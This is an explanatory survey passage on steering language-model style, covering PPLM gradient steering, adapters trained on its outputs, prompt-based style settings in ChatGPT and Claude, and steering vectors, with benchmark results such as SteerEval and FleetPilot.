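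The contrast roughly doubled the time per token because the model had to run twice, while the reward model added only 4%. Scores fell at high reward weights, and slightly when Kim and colleagues raised the contrast weight from 2 to 3. The combined method also raised the score of the larger Llama 3.1 8B, but by less, from 3.91 to 4.32.

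## Steering with a classifier's gradients, and storing the result in adapters

Weighted decoding adjusts the scores for possible next words after the model has computed them. PPLM, the method Dathathri and colleagues introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changes activations inside the network, so the model computes different scores. The model's weights stay the same, and a new attribute needs only a word list or a small classifier.

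### The gradient update

These models are transformers, which compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. To predict the next token, the network compares the current position with the keys of all earlier tokens, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. The software stores the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

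Earlier tokens affect the next prediction only through this cache, H, so changing H can change everything the model generates next. Changing H leaves the words of the message about the painted kitchen the same, but the network processes it more like a message that calls for a cheerful answer.

PPLM goes through these steps for every token it writes:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the text has the attribute a.
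2. The software computes the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, which shows how much it would change if each number in H rose slightly.
3. The software moves H a small step in the direction that raises the probability. It usually repeats the first three steps 3 to 10 times.
4. The model predicts the next token from the changed cache.
5. The software blends this prediction with the original one and draws a token.

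With ΔH for the total change, which starts at zero, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, measured separately in each layer. With γ = 1, every step has the same length, however steep the gradient is. The software often changes only the most recent part of the cache. A sample command in Dathathri and colleagues' released code steers a text beginning "The potato" towards military topics, using three updates of size 0.03 and a window of five tokens.

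#### What the classifier contributes

The classifier is a single layer. It averages the model's last-layer activations over the text so far, and compares this average, s, with one list of weights per attribute. If w_a is the list for attribute a, then

p(a | s) = exp(w_a · s) / Σ exp(w_b · s), summed over all attributes b

and the gradient with respect to s is

w_a − Σ p(b | s) w_b

The update therefore pushes the average towards the weights of the requested attribute and away from those of the attributes that currently look likely. Changing s requires backpropagating through the network to the keys and values, which makes the change depend on the conversation but also makes each update slow.

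The classifier also needs activations for the next word before the model has chosen it. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so Dathathri and colleagues feed the network a blend of all the words, weighted by their current probabilities, and classify the resulting activations. The method looks only one token ahead, unlike FUDGE's classifier, which predicts the attribute of the finished text.

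#### Keeping the text fluent

PPLM has two safeguards against text that satisfies the classifier but makes no sense. The first is a KL penalty on the next-word probabilities, with a weight of 0.01. The second combines the steered and the original probabilities:

p(w) ∝ p_steered(w)^κ × p_base(w)^(1−κ)

At κ = 0 the base model is unchanged, and at κ = 1 only the steered prediction counts. Values from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. Combining the predictions this way hardly affects words that are reasonably likely under both, but it lowers the scores of words that are very unlikely under the base model. For example, at κ = 0.9, a word with a steered probability of 0.3 and a base probability of one in a million gets a score of about 0.085 before rescaling.

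The software can also write several texts, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one that the classifier scores highest. This selection needs no gradients, so it also works with an unsteered model.

### Topics from a list of words

For a topic, a word list can replace the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues wrote lists for seven topics, including science, religion and space, and defined the attribute's log-probability as

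log p(a) = log Σ p(wᵢ), summed over the words on the list

where p(wᵢ) is the model's probability that wᵢ comes next. If "team", "match" and "goal" have probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, the sum is 0.004, and the updates change the cache to make it larger.

Weighted decoding can raise the probabilities of the listed words directly, but changing the cache also makes related words more likely. In one text steered this way towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". When human judges compared the two methods, they found 35.7% of the texts from weighted decoding on topic and 47.8% of those from PPLM.

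### How much the gradients add

Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradients and the selection separately on GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The topic test used 420 texts per version of the method, and the sentiment test used 45 for each of two sentiments. People judged the topic or sentiment of the texts and rated their fluency out of five.

| Version | On topic | Fluency, topics | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
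|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, one text | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients, one text | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Choosing among a few generated texts improved control of sentiment as much as the gradients did, because GPT-2 writes positive and negative sentences fairly often. This selection hardly helped with space or religion, which GPT-2 rarely writes about unprompted. The gradients reduced fluency, especially for sentiment, and selection recovered part of the lost fluency.

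With both, PPLM roughly matched CTRL, which was trained on control codes and has nearly five times as many parameters. PPLM scored 56.0% against CTRL's 50.0% for topics, and 70.0% against 76.7% for sentiment.

The classifier had learned sentiment from film reviews but also worked on texts about other subjects. A positive text beginning "The chicken" praised a moist, perfectly cooked meal. The negative version changed the subject instead of writing negatively about chicken. It turned the opening into "The chickenpox epidemic" and warned of a bad flu season.

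Reversing the gradient steers the model away from an attribute. With a toxicity classifier, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% when the prompts were strings designed to provoke them. For three ordinary openings that named ethnic or religious groups, toxicity fell for two but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

### From continuing a text to answering a message

Madotto and colleagues applied PPLM to DialoGPT, with the dialogue history as the opening text. They took 100 general conversations and moved a window of two turns along each, which gave 1,100 short histories. Their classifiers learned six attributes (positive, negative, question, business, science and technology, and sport) from labelled sentences without a dialogue history.

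Every method in the comparison, including unsteered DialoGPT, generated ten candidate replies for each history and kept the one that the attribute classifier scored highest. The differences between the methods therefore show what steering adds to this selection.

PPLM was far too slow for a chat. On one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, it took 148.5 seconds per token, or about 50 minutes for a twenty-token reply. The settings probably account for some of the slowness, because the GeDi paper reports 3.1 seconds per token for the same method. The training commands in Madotto and colleagues' released code set 25 iterations for five of the attributes and 75 for the negative one. If these are updates per token, they updated the cache far more often than Dathathri and colleagues, who used 3 to 10 updates per token.

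### One adapter per attribute

Madotto and colleagues therefore used PPLM only to produce training data. They used it to generate replies to 80% of the histories for each attribute, and trained a small add-on to DialoGPT, called a residual adapter, on these replies. They kept the other 20% of the histories for testing.

An adapter is a small network placed after each layer of the model. With o for the activations that leave the layer, it computes

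Adapter(o) = o + ReLU( LN(o) · W_E ) · W_D

LN rescales the activations to a standard range. W_E compresses them from d numbers to a smaller number m, ReLU sets negative results to zero, and W_D expands them back to d. The adapter adds the result to the original activations, so it learns only a correction. If W_D were all zeros, the model would behave as it does without the adapter.

The compression keeps the adapter small. If d is 1,000 and m is 100, the two matrices hold 200,000 weights, compared with a million for a full 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The adapter for each attribute added less than 1.5% to DialoGPT's parameter count.

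Training uses the ordinary language-model loss on PPLM's replies and updates only the adapter's weights. The finished model writes replies without a classifier or gradients. It took 0.123 seconds per token, about 1,200 times faster than PPLM.

Generating the training data is still slow. At 148.5 seconds per token, 880 replies of twenty tokens would take a month on a single GPU. But PPLM has to generate the data only once per attribute, and the adapter makes up the time after writing roughly as many replies as PPLM wrote for its training.

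#### The student does better than its teacher

The attribute percentages below come from separate classifiers, except in the row for the classifier used in steering. GPT-2 measured the perplexity.

| Measure | DialoGPT | Weighted decoding | PPLM | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 39.60 | 53.03 | 45.86 | 41.57 |
| Distinct single words | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Distinct two-word runs | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
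| Distinct three-word runs | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Attribute, by the steering classifier | 46.5% | 50.2% | 73.3% | 96.5% |
| Positive | 65.7% | 58.2% | 75.1% | 93.0% |
| Negative | 19.4% | 28.9% | 51.7% | 73.1% |
| Business | 17.4% | 19.4% | 47.3% | 68.7% |
| Science and technology | 91.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Sport | 27.9% | 36.8% | 59.2% | 83.1% |

The adapters beat PPLM on every attribute, although they learned from its replies. One likely reason is that the attribute is the main thing those replies have in common, so an adapter trained on hundreds of them learns it, while the quirks of individual gradient updates largely cancel out. The software then picks the best of ten replies again, this time from better candidates.

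The same process makes the replies more uniform. The share of distinct single words fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and some replies repeated words, as in "so so bad". This partly explains the low perplexity, since stock phrases are easy to predict. The perplexity figures cover the dialogue history as well as the reply, which makes the methods look more alike than they are.

The published overall attribute scores range from 32.9% for DialoGPT to 70.0% for the adapters. They are well below the averages of the scores for these five attributes, so the individual scores are a better guide. No separate classifier checked the question attribute.

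People made 4,200 judgements, choosing between two replies to the same conversation history or answering "both" or "neither". For expressing the attribute, they ranked the adapters first, then PPLM, weighted decoding, DialoGPT and finally the human replies. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between weighted decoding and DialoGPT. The human replies came last because their writers had no attribute to aim for. The four methods did not differ significantly in how human their replies seemed, and all were judged slightly less human than the real human replies.

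#### Adding and combining attributes

Each adapter trains separately, so a new one cannot damage the others. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) tested this on a larger scale with 37 kinds of practical dialogue, such as booking hotels and taxis. A model that learned them one after another, with a separate adapter for each, recognised what users wanted 90.5% of the time. An ordinary model trained in sequence scored 4.1%, because each round of training overwrote the last. Training on all 37 kinds together reached 95.5%.

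In that test, the software chose the adapter with the lowest perplexity on the user's message. This works for hotels and taxis because the message indicates the task. It would not work for style, since a message about a painted kitchen doesn't show whether the user wants a cheerful or a dry answer.

Combining attributes is easier with PPLM than with adapters. Dathathri and colleagues used several attributes at once to produce a positive text and a negative text about politics. With adapters, the straightforward approach is to generate a new set of PPLM replies and train a new adapter for each combination.

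### Why some attributes resist

Much of the difference between attributes comes from DialoGPT's existing tendencies. After selection, 91% of its replies already counted as science and technology and 66% as positive. Madotto and colleagues suggest that Reddit users often discuss technology, so even a question about what the model does for a living can lead to "I am a computer science student". DialoGPT's developers also removed offensive text, which may have made its replies more positive.

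Negative replies therefore require stronger steering, which can make them less fluent. Madotto and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates, and found that few settings gave replies that were both negative and fluent. A wider range of settings worked for positive replies. For either sentiment, fluency collapsed when the step size and the number of updates were both too high.

They also read 200 of the adapters' replies and found three causes of problems. The most basic was the dialogue history. A reply has to answer a particular message, whereas a text that begins "The potato" can continue in almost any way. The adapters produced natural, on-topic replies to open-ended histories, but their replies to more specific ones could seem abrupt.

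Narrow vocabulary was another problem. Negative replies often contained "horrible", "terrible" or "worst", and positive ones "beautiful", "happy" or "wonderful". In one conversation, someone has put up an artificial Christmas tree with LED lights. These are the negative replies:

| Method | Reply |
|---|---|
| DialoGPT | "That sounds awesome", followed by a plan to start decorating |
| Weighted decoding | A remark about the meaning of an invented word, "ecoreneive" |
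| PPLM | "I'm not a fan of LEDs in general. They always seem to fail." |
| Adapter | "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." |

The adapter's reply is the most obviously negative, but it could follow almost any message. PPLM's reply is milder and responds to the lights. Classifiers and people asked about the attribute will tend to rate the adapter's reply higher, though many people would rather talk to PPLM.

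Business, which had the lowest score of the five attributes with both PPLM and the adapters, was hard for a different reason. Words such as "football" and "hockey" clearly belong to sport, and "android" and "software" to technology, but typical business words such as "car" and "store" turn up in all kinds of conversation, so a reply can use them without sounding as if it is about business.

More recent work also finds that the success of steering depends on the attribute and the text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts to train a program that uses the activations for the first few tokens to predict whether steering will work. The program reached an F1 score of about 0.7 out of 1 on new concepts. With such predictions, users can abandon a bad setting before the model has written the whole text.

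### Six attributes and 217 styles

When Smith and colleagues used PPLM with 217 styles, their classifier recognised the requested style only 1.7% of the time. Their experiment and Madotto and colleagues' started from very different rates, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other.

In Madotto and colleagues' test, PPLM raised the frequency of negative, business and sport replies from around 20% to around 50%. This multiplied their odds by about four, from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 1. With the 217 styles, the best of ten unsteered replies had the right style 1.01% of the time, so multiplying the odds by four would have raised this to only about 4%.

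The actual result was 1.66%, which is an increase in the odds by a factor of about 1.7, so the steering was also weaker. The classifier is a plausible cause. Even a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained entirely for the task identified only 13% of the styles, and PPLM used a single layer on top of a model that had not learned the styles. This matters because the gradient update for "kind" subtracts the weights of every other style that seems likely, including "caring" and "warm", so little useful direction remains. If the reply is warm instead of kind, the scoring counts it as a failure.

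In Smith and colleagues' sentiment test, by contrast, half of the unsteered texts already had the right sentiment, and choosing the best of ten raised this to 73.3%. Adding gradients raised it only to 76.7%, or about three more texts out of 90. Gradients therefore seem most useful for attributes that a classifier recognises well but that the model produces too rarely for selection to be enough.

Adapters would not solve the problem of the 217 styles, because they learn from replies that PPLM generates. If fewer than 2% of the replies meant to be kind are recognisably kind, the adapter has little to learn from.

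### What remains in use

PPLM in its original form would be an unlikely choice for a chat assistant today, but several of its parts are still used. *Every picture tells a story* (2022) reused Madotto and colleagues' adapters to control the style of stories about images.

Gradient steering now takes less computation. K-Steering, introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025), trains one small network to recognise several attributes from the activations of a single layer. It then follows the network's gradient to change those activations directly, without computing gradients through the language model. Because the network has two hidden layers, the best steering direction can vary with the text. A single gradient can also steer towards several attributes and away from others at the same time.

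The paper tested K-Steering on three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six tones: casual, cautious, concise, empathetic, expert and helpful. A separate classifier measured how much the probability of the requested tone rose. For a single tone, the increase was 0.17 to 0.46 with K-Steering and 0.11 to 0.24 with a fixed steering vector. For three tones at once, the increase was at most 0.09. The paper reports that K-Steering did better in every model, but for two tones at once in Mistral 7B, the fixed vector produced the larger increase, 0.12 compared with 0.09.

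Oozeer and colleagues gave an LLM judge the cases where the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most, and it agreed with the classifier about which method was better in only 10 of 15. K-Steering left scores on a small set of general-knowledge questions unchanged, while fixed vectors lowered them slightly in most cases. Repeated small updates worked better than a single update of the same total size, but large updates still made the text incoherent, as with PPLM.

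*Kernelized Activation Steering* (October 2026) takes a related approach but uses stored examples instead of a trained classifier. It moves the current activation towards examples that have the attribute and away from examples that don't, so the steering direction again depends on the text.

Later methods also edit the cache, but without gradients. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) makes one precomputed change to the stored keys and values, which adds almost no computation per token. Results in *Knowledge Packs* (2026) suggest changing only the values. Changing both cut coherence to 27%, whereas changing only the values had an effect without making the text incoherent. The keys in that model also encode each token's position, so altering them can disrupt which earlier words the network draws on. GPT-2 handles position differently, which may be why PPLM could change both.

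Adapters are still common, mostly in the form of LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the model's weight matrices. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with a method that keeps the steering direction fixed but adjusts the steering strength to the text. This method matches or outperforms LoRA when labelled data are scarce.

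Of the ideas in this work, using a slow method to train a fast one has lasted best. BIG5-CHAT likewise used steered dialogues as training data. In open character training, a prompted model generates the training data, as PPLM did for the adapters, but without a classifier.

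## Instructions in the prompt and vectors added to activations

Chat models learn to follow instructions during post-training, so a developer can often get a cheerful reply by writing "Reply cheerfully" in the system prompt. This requires no labelled dialogues, classifier or reward for cheerfulness. The company that built the model did have to collect examples of instructions and good answers, but only once, and the same training works for any style the model can recognise by name.

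If a style is hard to describe, the developer can put a few examples in the prompt. The model follows the pattern without any change to its weights. The examples take up space in the prompt, and the model must process them with every message, but three or four are often enough, and a person can write them in a few minutes.

### Style settings in ChatGPT and Claude

Most users never write a system prompt, so the companies offer ready-made styles. ChatGPT has seven, which OpenAI calls personalities: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In OpenAI's sample answers to "Do ants farm fungi?", the Efficient answer gives the facts in four plain sentences. The Cynical answer gives much the same facts and adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive.

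The chosen personality applies to conversation but not necessarily to things the user asks ChatGPT to write, such as an email or code. A saved memory or a custom instruction can also override it. If a user has asked for serious replies, for example, the Quirky personality may hardly show.

Users can also set four characteristics separately to More, Default or Less: warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines less warmth as a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness, so the setting should change the style but not the content. In its example about job interviews, the warmer answer begins "You've got this", while the cooler one begins with company research. OpenAI announced these settings in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

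A style setting may involve more than a prompt. The Nerdy personality, which OpenAI retired in March 2026, combined a system prompt asking for a "playful and wise AI mentor" with the training reward that spread the model's habit of mentioning goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

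Anthropic has moved further towards controlling style through plain text. Claude used to have a menu of styles, and it could create a custom one from samples of a user's writing (Anthropic, *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style*). Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces that the menu is being removed. Custom styles become skills, which users switch on with a typed command, and the Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles disappear. The company suggests that people who liked those three describe the same tone in their written instructions.

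In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, writes that many people prefer simple, guided control, while power users want much finer settings. She also admits that ChatGPT did not always follow custom instructions and sometimes kept using em dashes after users had told it to stop.

### Steering vectors

Like its forerunner PPLM, a steering vector changes a model's activations, but it is usually computed only once, whereas PPLM computes a new change for every token.

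The commonest recipe starts with contrasting pairs of answers, one with the attribute and one without it. The software runs both answers through the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token. With aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the two recordings from pair i, the steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

While the model writes a reply, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

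h + λv

The strength λ sets how much of the vector is added. A positive λ steers towards the attribute and a negative one steers away from it (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026). Activation Addition uses a single pair and adds the vector at one token, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token of the reply (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

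#### A small example

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives these activations for two questions, each with a cheerful and a plain answer (all the numbers are invented):

| | Cheerful answer | Plain answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a kitchen | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 4, 0) |
| Question about a holiday | (4, 3, 6) | (1, 1, 6) | (3, 2, 0) |
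| Average | | | (2, 3, 0) |

The third number depends on the subject, 1 for the kitchen and 6 for the holiday. Both answers in a pair have the same subject, so this number cancels and only the tone is left in the vector.

Now someone writes "I finally finished painting the kitchen", and the model's activation before the first word of its reply is (1, 0, 4). With λ = 0.5, the software changes this to (2, 1.5, 4).

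Suppose the vector is added at the end of the network, where the model scores each word by multiplying the activations by that word's weights and adding up the results. If the weights for "Nice" are (0.4, 0.4, 0), the vector raises its score by 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4 = 2 for each unit of λ. If the weights for "How" are (0.1, −0.4, 0.3), the vector lowers its score by 1 for each unit of λ. Suppose the vector doesn't change the scores of any other words.

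| λ | "Nice" | "How" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At λ = 2, nearly every reply would begin with "Nice". The software would also add the same vector before every later word, whether or not a cheerful word belongs there, which helps explain why strong steering makes text repetitive.

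#### Layer and strength

Developers usually add the vector to a middle layer, and the later layers transform the change in ways that are hard to predict. A small addition changes the final word scores roughly in proportion to its size, but a large one may not. They therefore try several layers and strengths and keep the combination that works best on a few test questions.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* aims to shorten this search by first examining the geometry of the activations. One measure is how well activations with the attribute separate from those without it along the steering vector. If the two groups overlap heavily at a layer, the difference between their averages is a less reliable steering direction there.

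Principal component analysis (PCA) can also find the vector, by deriving it from the main pattern of variation in the activations. RePS instead trains the vector with an objective based on preferences between answers, much as preference training adjusts a whole model. Training the vector takes more computation than averaging, but it optimises the vector for the text the model writes.

#### How many pairs, and who writes them

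Activation Addition can work with a single pair, but a vector computed from so little data also captures any other differences between the two texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs with a reference vector computed from 500. More pairs generally brought the vector closer to the reference, but some datasets needed many more than others. The study used 250 pairs by default.

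Language models write most of these pairs. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes the pairs as simple to build in practice, but also lists the need for them as a limitation of steering methods in general.

The persona-vectors method of 2025 starts from the name of a trait. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use it as follows:

1. The software generates 20 training questions, five instructions that bring out the trait and five that bring out its opposite.
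2. It puts each instruction before each question, which gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it.
3. The model that will later be steered answers each prompt ten times, so there are 1,000 answers of each kind.
4. An LLM judge removes incoherent answers and those that failed to follow the instruction.

The vector comes from the activations for the remaining answers. The method needs no hand labelling, but it works only if the model can already produce the trait when prompted.

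### SteerEval: broad aims and exact wording

Xu and colleagues built a test set called SteerEval to compare requests in the prompt with steering vectors. It covers three domains, and each has three levels of detail:

| Domain | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | Be more redundant | Follow a statement with a paraphrase | Include "(i.e.," |
| Sentiment | Show high enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
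| Personality | Show autonomy | Present decisions as one's own | Include "self-authored" |

Each of the nine combinations has eight concepts, making 72 in all. Each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing settings and 30 for testing, which makes 7,560 questions across all the concepts. Each question has one answer that fits the concept and one that shows the opposite.

A language model wrote the concepts, questions and answers, and human annotators checked them. The software also took two precautions that matter for steering. It rewrote questions that hinted at the concept, because a question about parties, for example, would draw an enthusiastic answer anyway, and it kept the two answers in each pair as similar as possible.

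Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

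These are the results for Gemma, averaged over the three domains:

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Request in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Request with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Vector from PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Vector from difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
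| Vector trained with RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for the vectors at each level, such as 2.76 for difference of means on broad aims and 0.07 on exact wording. The table is computed from the paper's detailed results, which don't match these figures but show the same pattern.

For broad aims, the better vectors did as well overall as requests. Responses produced with these vectors expressed the concept more strongly, with an average concept score of 3.02 for difference of means and 3.10 for RePS, compared with 2.66 for a plain request. However, losses in fluency and instruction-following cancelled this advantage.

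The difference-of-means vector was useless for exact wording. A prompt can name the word "hooray", and the model needs to write it only once. The vector pushes equally at every token, so it can't make the model write "hooray" once and then stop. Increasing the strength often made replies worse while the concept score stayed low. RePS did better, probably because its training rewards the finished answer, but it still did far worse than a one-sentence prompt.

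The other two models, Qwen and Llama, followed the same pattern. A plain request averaged 2.90 on both, compared with about 2.2 for RePS and 1.9 for difference of means. Adding three examples helped them more than it helped Gemma, raising the average to 3.24 for Qwen and 3.35 for Llama. With the examples, prompts also beat the vectors on broad aims. In a separate test with up to 16 examples, the first few gave most of the benefit for broad aims and manner. For exact wording, additional examples helped less and sometimes did harm, perhaps because the model copied incidental details from them.

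SteerEval tests one question and one concept at a time. The researchers don't claim to have found the best settings for every vector. They used only five questions to choose the strength, so some vectors probably ran at a poor setting. Better tuning might close some of the gap on manner, but it seems unlikely to raise 0.09 to 3.12.

### Whether readers notice the difference

Nearly all the early evidence that steering vectors work came from automatic judges. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) instead had 190 native English speakers rate the results of steering an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 towards six emotions.

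The researchers computed the vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, rather than from pairs. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, then subtracted the average of the other categories from the average for joy to get the vector for joy. They did this at every layer and used the same strength λ throughout.

For each of 19 prompts, the model wrote texts at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten people per prompt rated the texts from 0 to 7 on every emotion and on how easy they were to understand. The table shows the average rating of the target emotion.

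| Emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at λ = 0.35 | Labelled comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 881 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 814 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 19,440 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 3,622 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 5,682 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 5,839 |

Raters clearly noticed five of the six emotions. Surprise didn't work at all, and the raters hardly agreed about it. A shortage of labels doesn't explain this, because disgust and fear had the fewest labelled comments and the largest effects. Fewer than a thousand labelled sentences can therefore be enough for a new style, and they don't have to be replies.

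The texts stayed clear up to a strength of about 0.15. Above that, clarity declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. The raters' average score for joy peaked at 4.63 with λ = 0.30 and then fell, so stronger steering didn't always make the text more joyful. The useful range also depends on how many layers receive the vector, so a strength that works in one setup can be far too high or low in another.

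Readers in the study perceived the vectors' effects, but the study doesn't show that vectors are the best way to produce them, because nobody rated texts from a model that had simply been asked to sound disgusted.

### Vectors that imitate prompts

If prompts usually control a model better than vectors do, one way to improve vectors is to copy what prompts do to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this effect directly. They had a model write a reply under a steering prompt, then ran the same reply through the model twice, once with the steering prompt in front and once without it. The prompt's effect at each token is the difference between the two sets of activations.

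That effect varies greatly from token to token. In replies that a prompt had made sycophantic, it was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. An ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token, so it disturbs many that the prompt would have barely affected.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

h + λ s(h) v, where s(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

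The software computes s(h) from the current activation with one list of weights, w, and one number, b. Where s(h) is zero, the model continues as usual. Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations are as close as possible to those the prompt produced. Training uses only replies in which the prompt worked, so steering can in principle become more reliable than the prompt.

They tested three persona traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To compare the methods fairly, they set each vector's strength so that the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. An LLM judge then scored how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

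| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitates the prompt, one layer, fixed strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitates the prompt, one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitates the prompt, all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitates the prompt, all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
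| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength from token to token helped a lot when vectors were added to only one layer. With vectors in every layer, it made little difference, and on the smallest model a fixed strength worked better. The model's later layers seem able to redistribute the effect of a fixed-strength vector to the right tokens. Most of the improvement over difference of means therefore came from training the vectors to match the prompt and from using all the layers.

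The researchers also used AxBench, a 2025 test set with a much wider range of concepts. It takes 500 concepts per model from the features of a sparse autoencoder and provides 72 training examples for each concept. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
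| Best earlier vector in a single layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Imitates the prompt, all layers, varying strength | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The lead over prompting is small on the larger model. On the smaller one, the replies show more of the concept than with prompting but are noticeably less relevant to the question.

Exact requirements were again harder to meet with vectors. In a test of formatting instructions, the best vectors for Gemma-2-9B achieved 71.9% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for prompts. The trained vectors often failed to reproduce the activations that the prompt produced, which suggests that adding one direction per layer can't represent some instructions. Some instructions also contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, which a single vector for "use sections" can't specify.

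### Vectors from a user's own history

Some styles, such as one person's way of writing, have no name. In *Fleet Pilot*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute vectors for such styles from a user's past activity. Their method, FleetPilot, doesn't need a label or description of the style.

For each past item, such as a headline that a journalist wrote for an article, the software builds two inputs that both contain the article and the headline. One also contains similar items from that journalist's history, and the other contains items from other people. The software runs both inputs through the model and averages the activations over the headline for each. The difference between the two averages is the vector for that item. It shows how the model's processing of the headline changes when the input includes more of the journalist's own work instead of other people's.

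For a new request, FleetPilot finds the most similar past items, averages their vectors and adds the average to the model's activations as it writes. A user may write differently about parenting than about films, and this selection lets the style vary with the subject. FleetPilot stores two vectors per item, one from each of two points within a layer, and adds each average at the point its vectors came from. It also keeps examples from the user's history in the prompt.

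Du and colleagues tested it with 200 users on each task. For headlines and research abstracts, the score is the overlap of single words between the model's text and what the user wrote, where 1 is a perfect match. For the web task, the score is how often the model chose the right action for the user.

| Method | Headlines | Abstracts | Web actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, best number | 0.167 | 0.377 | 84.2% |
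| A separate adapter for each user | 0.178 | 0.385 | 83.9% |
| Persona vectors, best version | 0.171 | 0.395 | 84.6% |
| FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 85.7% |

FleetPilot came first on every task, but by small margins, and none of the tasks was a conversation. Word overlap is also a rough measure of style, because a method can raise it by guessing the topic better. The vectors may well contain some information about topic, since a user's history differs from other people's in topic and length as well as style, which Du and colleagues acknowledge.

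The practical advantages are clearer. With about six past items per user, FleetPilot scored 0.392 on abstracts, compared with 0.376 for the separate adapters. It stores less than a megabyte per user, while an adapter takes about 18 megabytes, and adding a new item requires computing new vectors but no training. Finding and adding the vectors made replies 6% to 16% slower.

### Is a vector worth the trouble?

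Diallo and colleagues give two main reasons to use a vector even though a request in the prompt is much simpler. The vector's strength is a number, so a developer can increase an emotion gradually, whereas it is hard to ask for exactly 30% more joy. A vector can also capture a style that people recognise in a collection of texts but can't easily describe.

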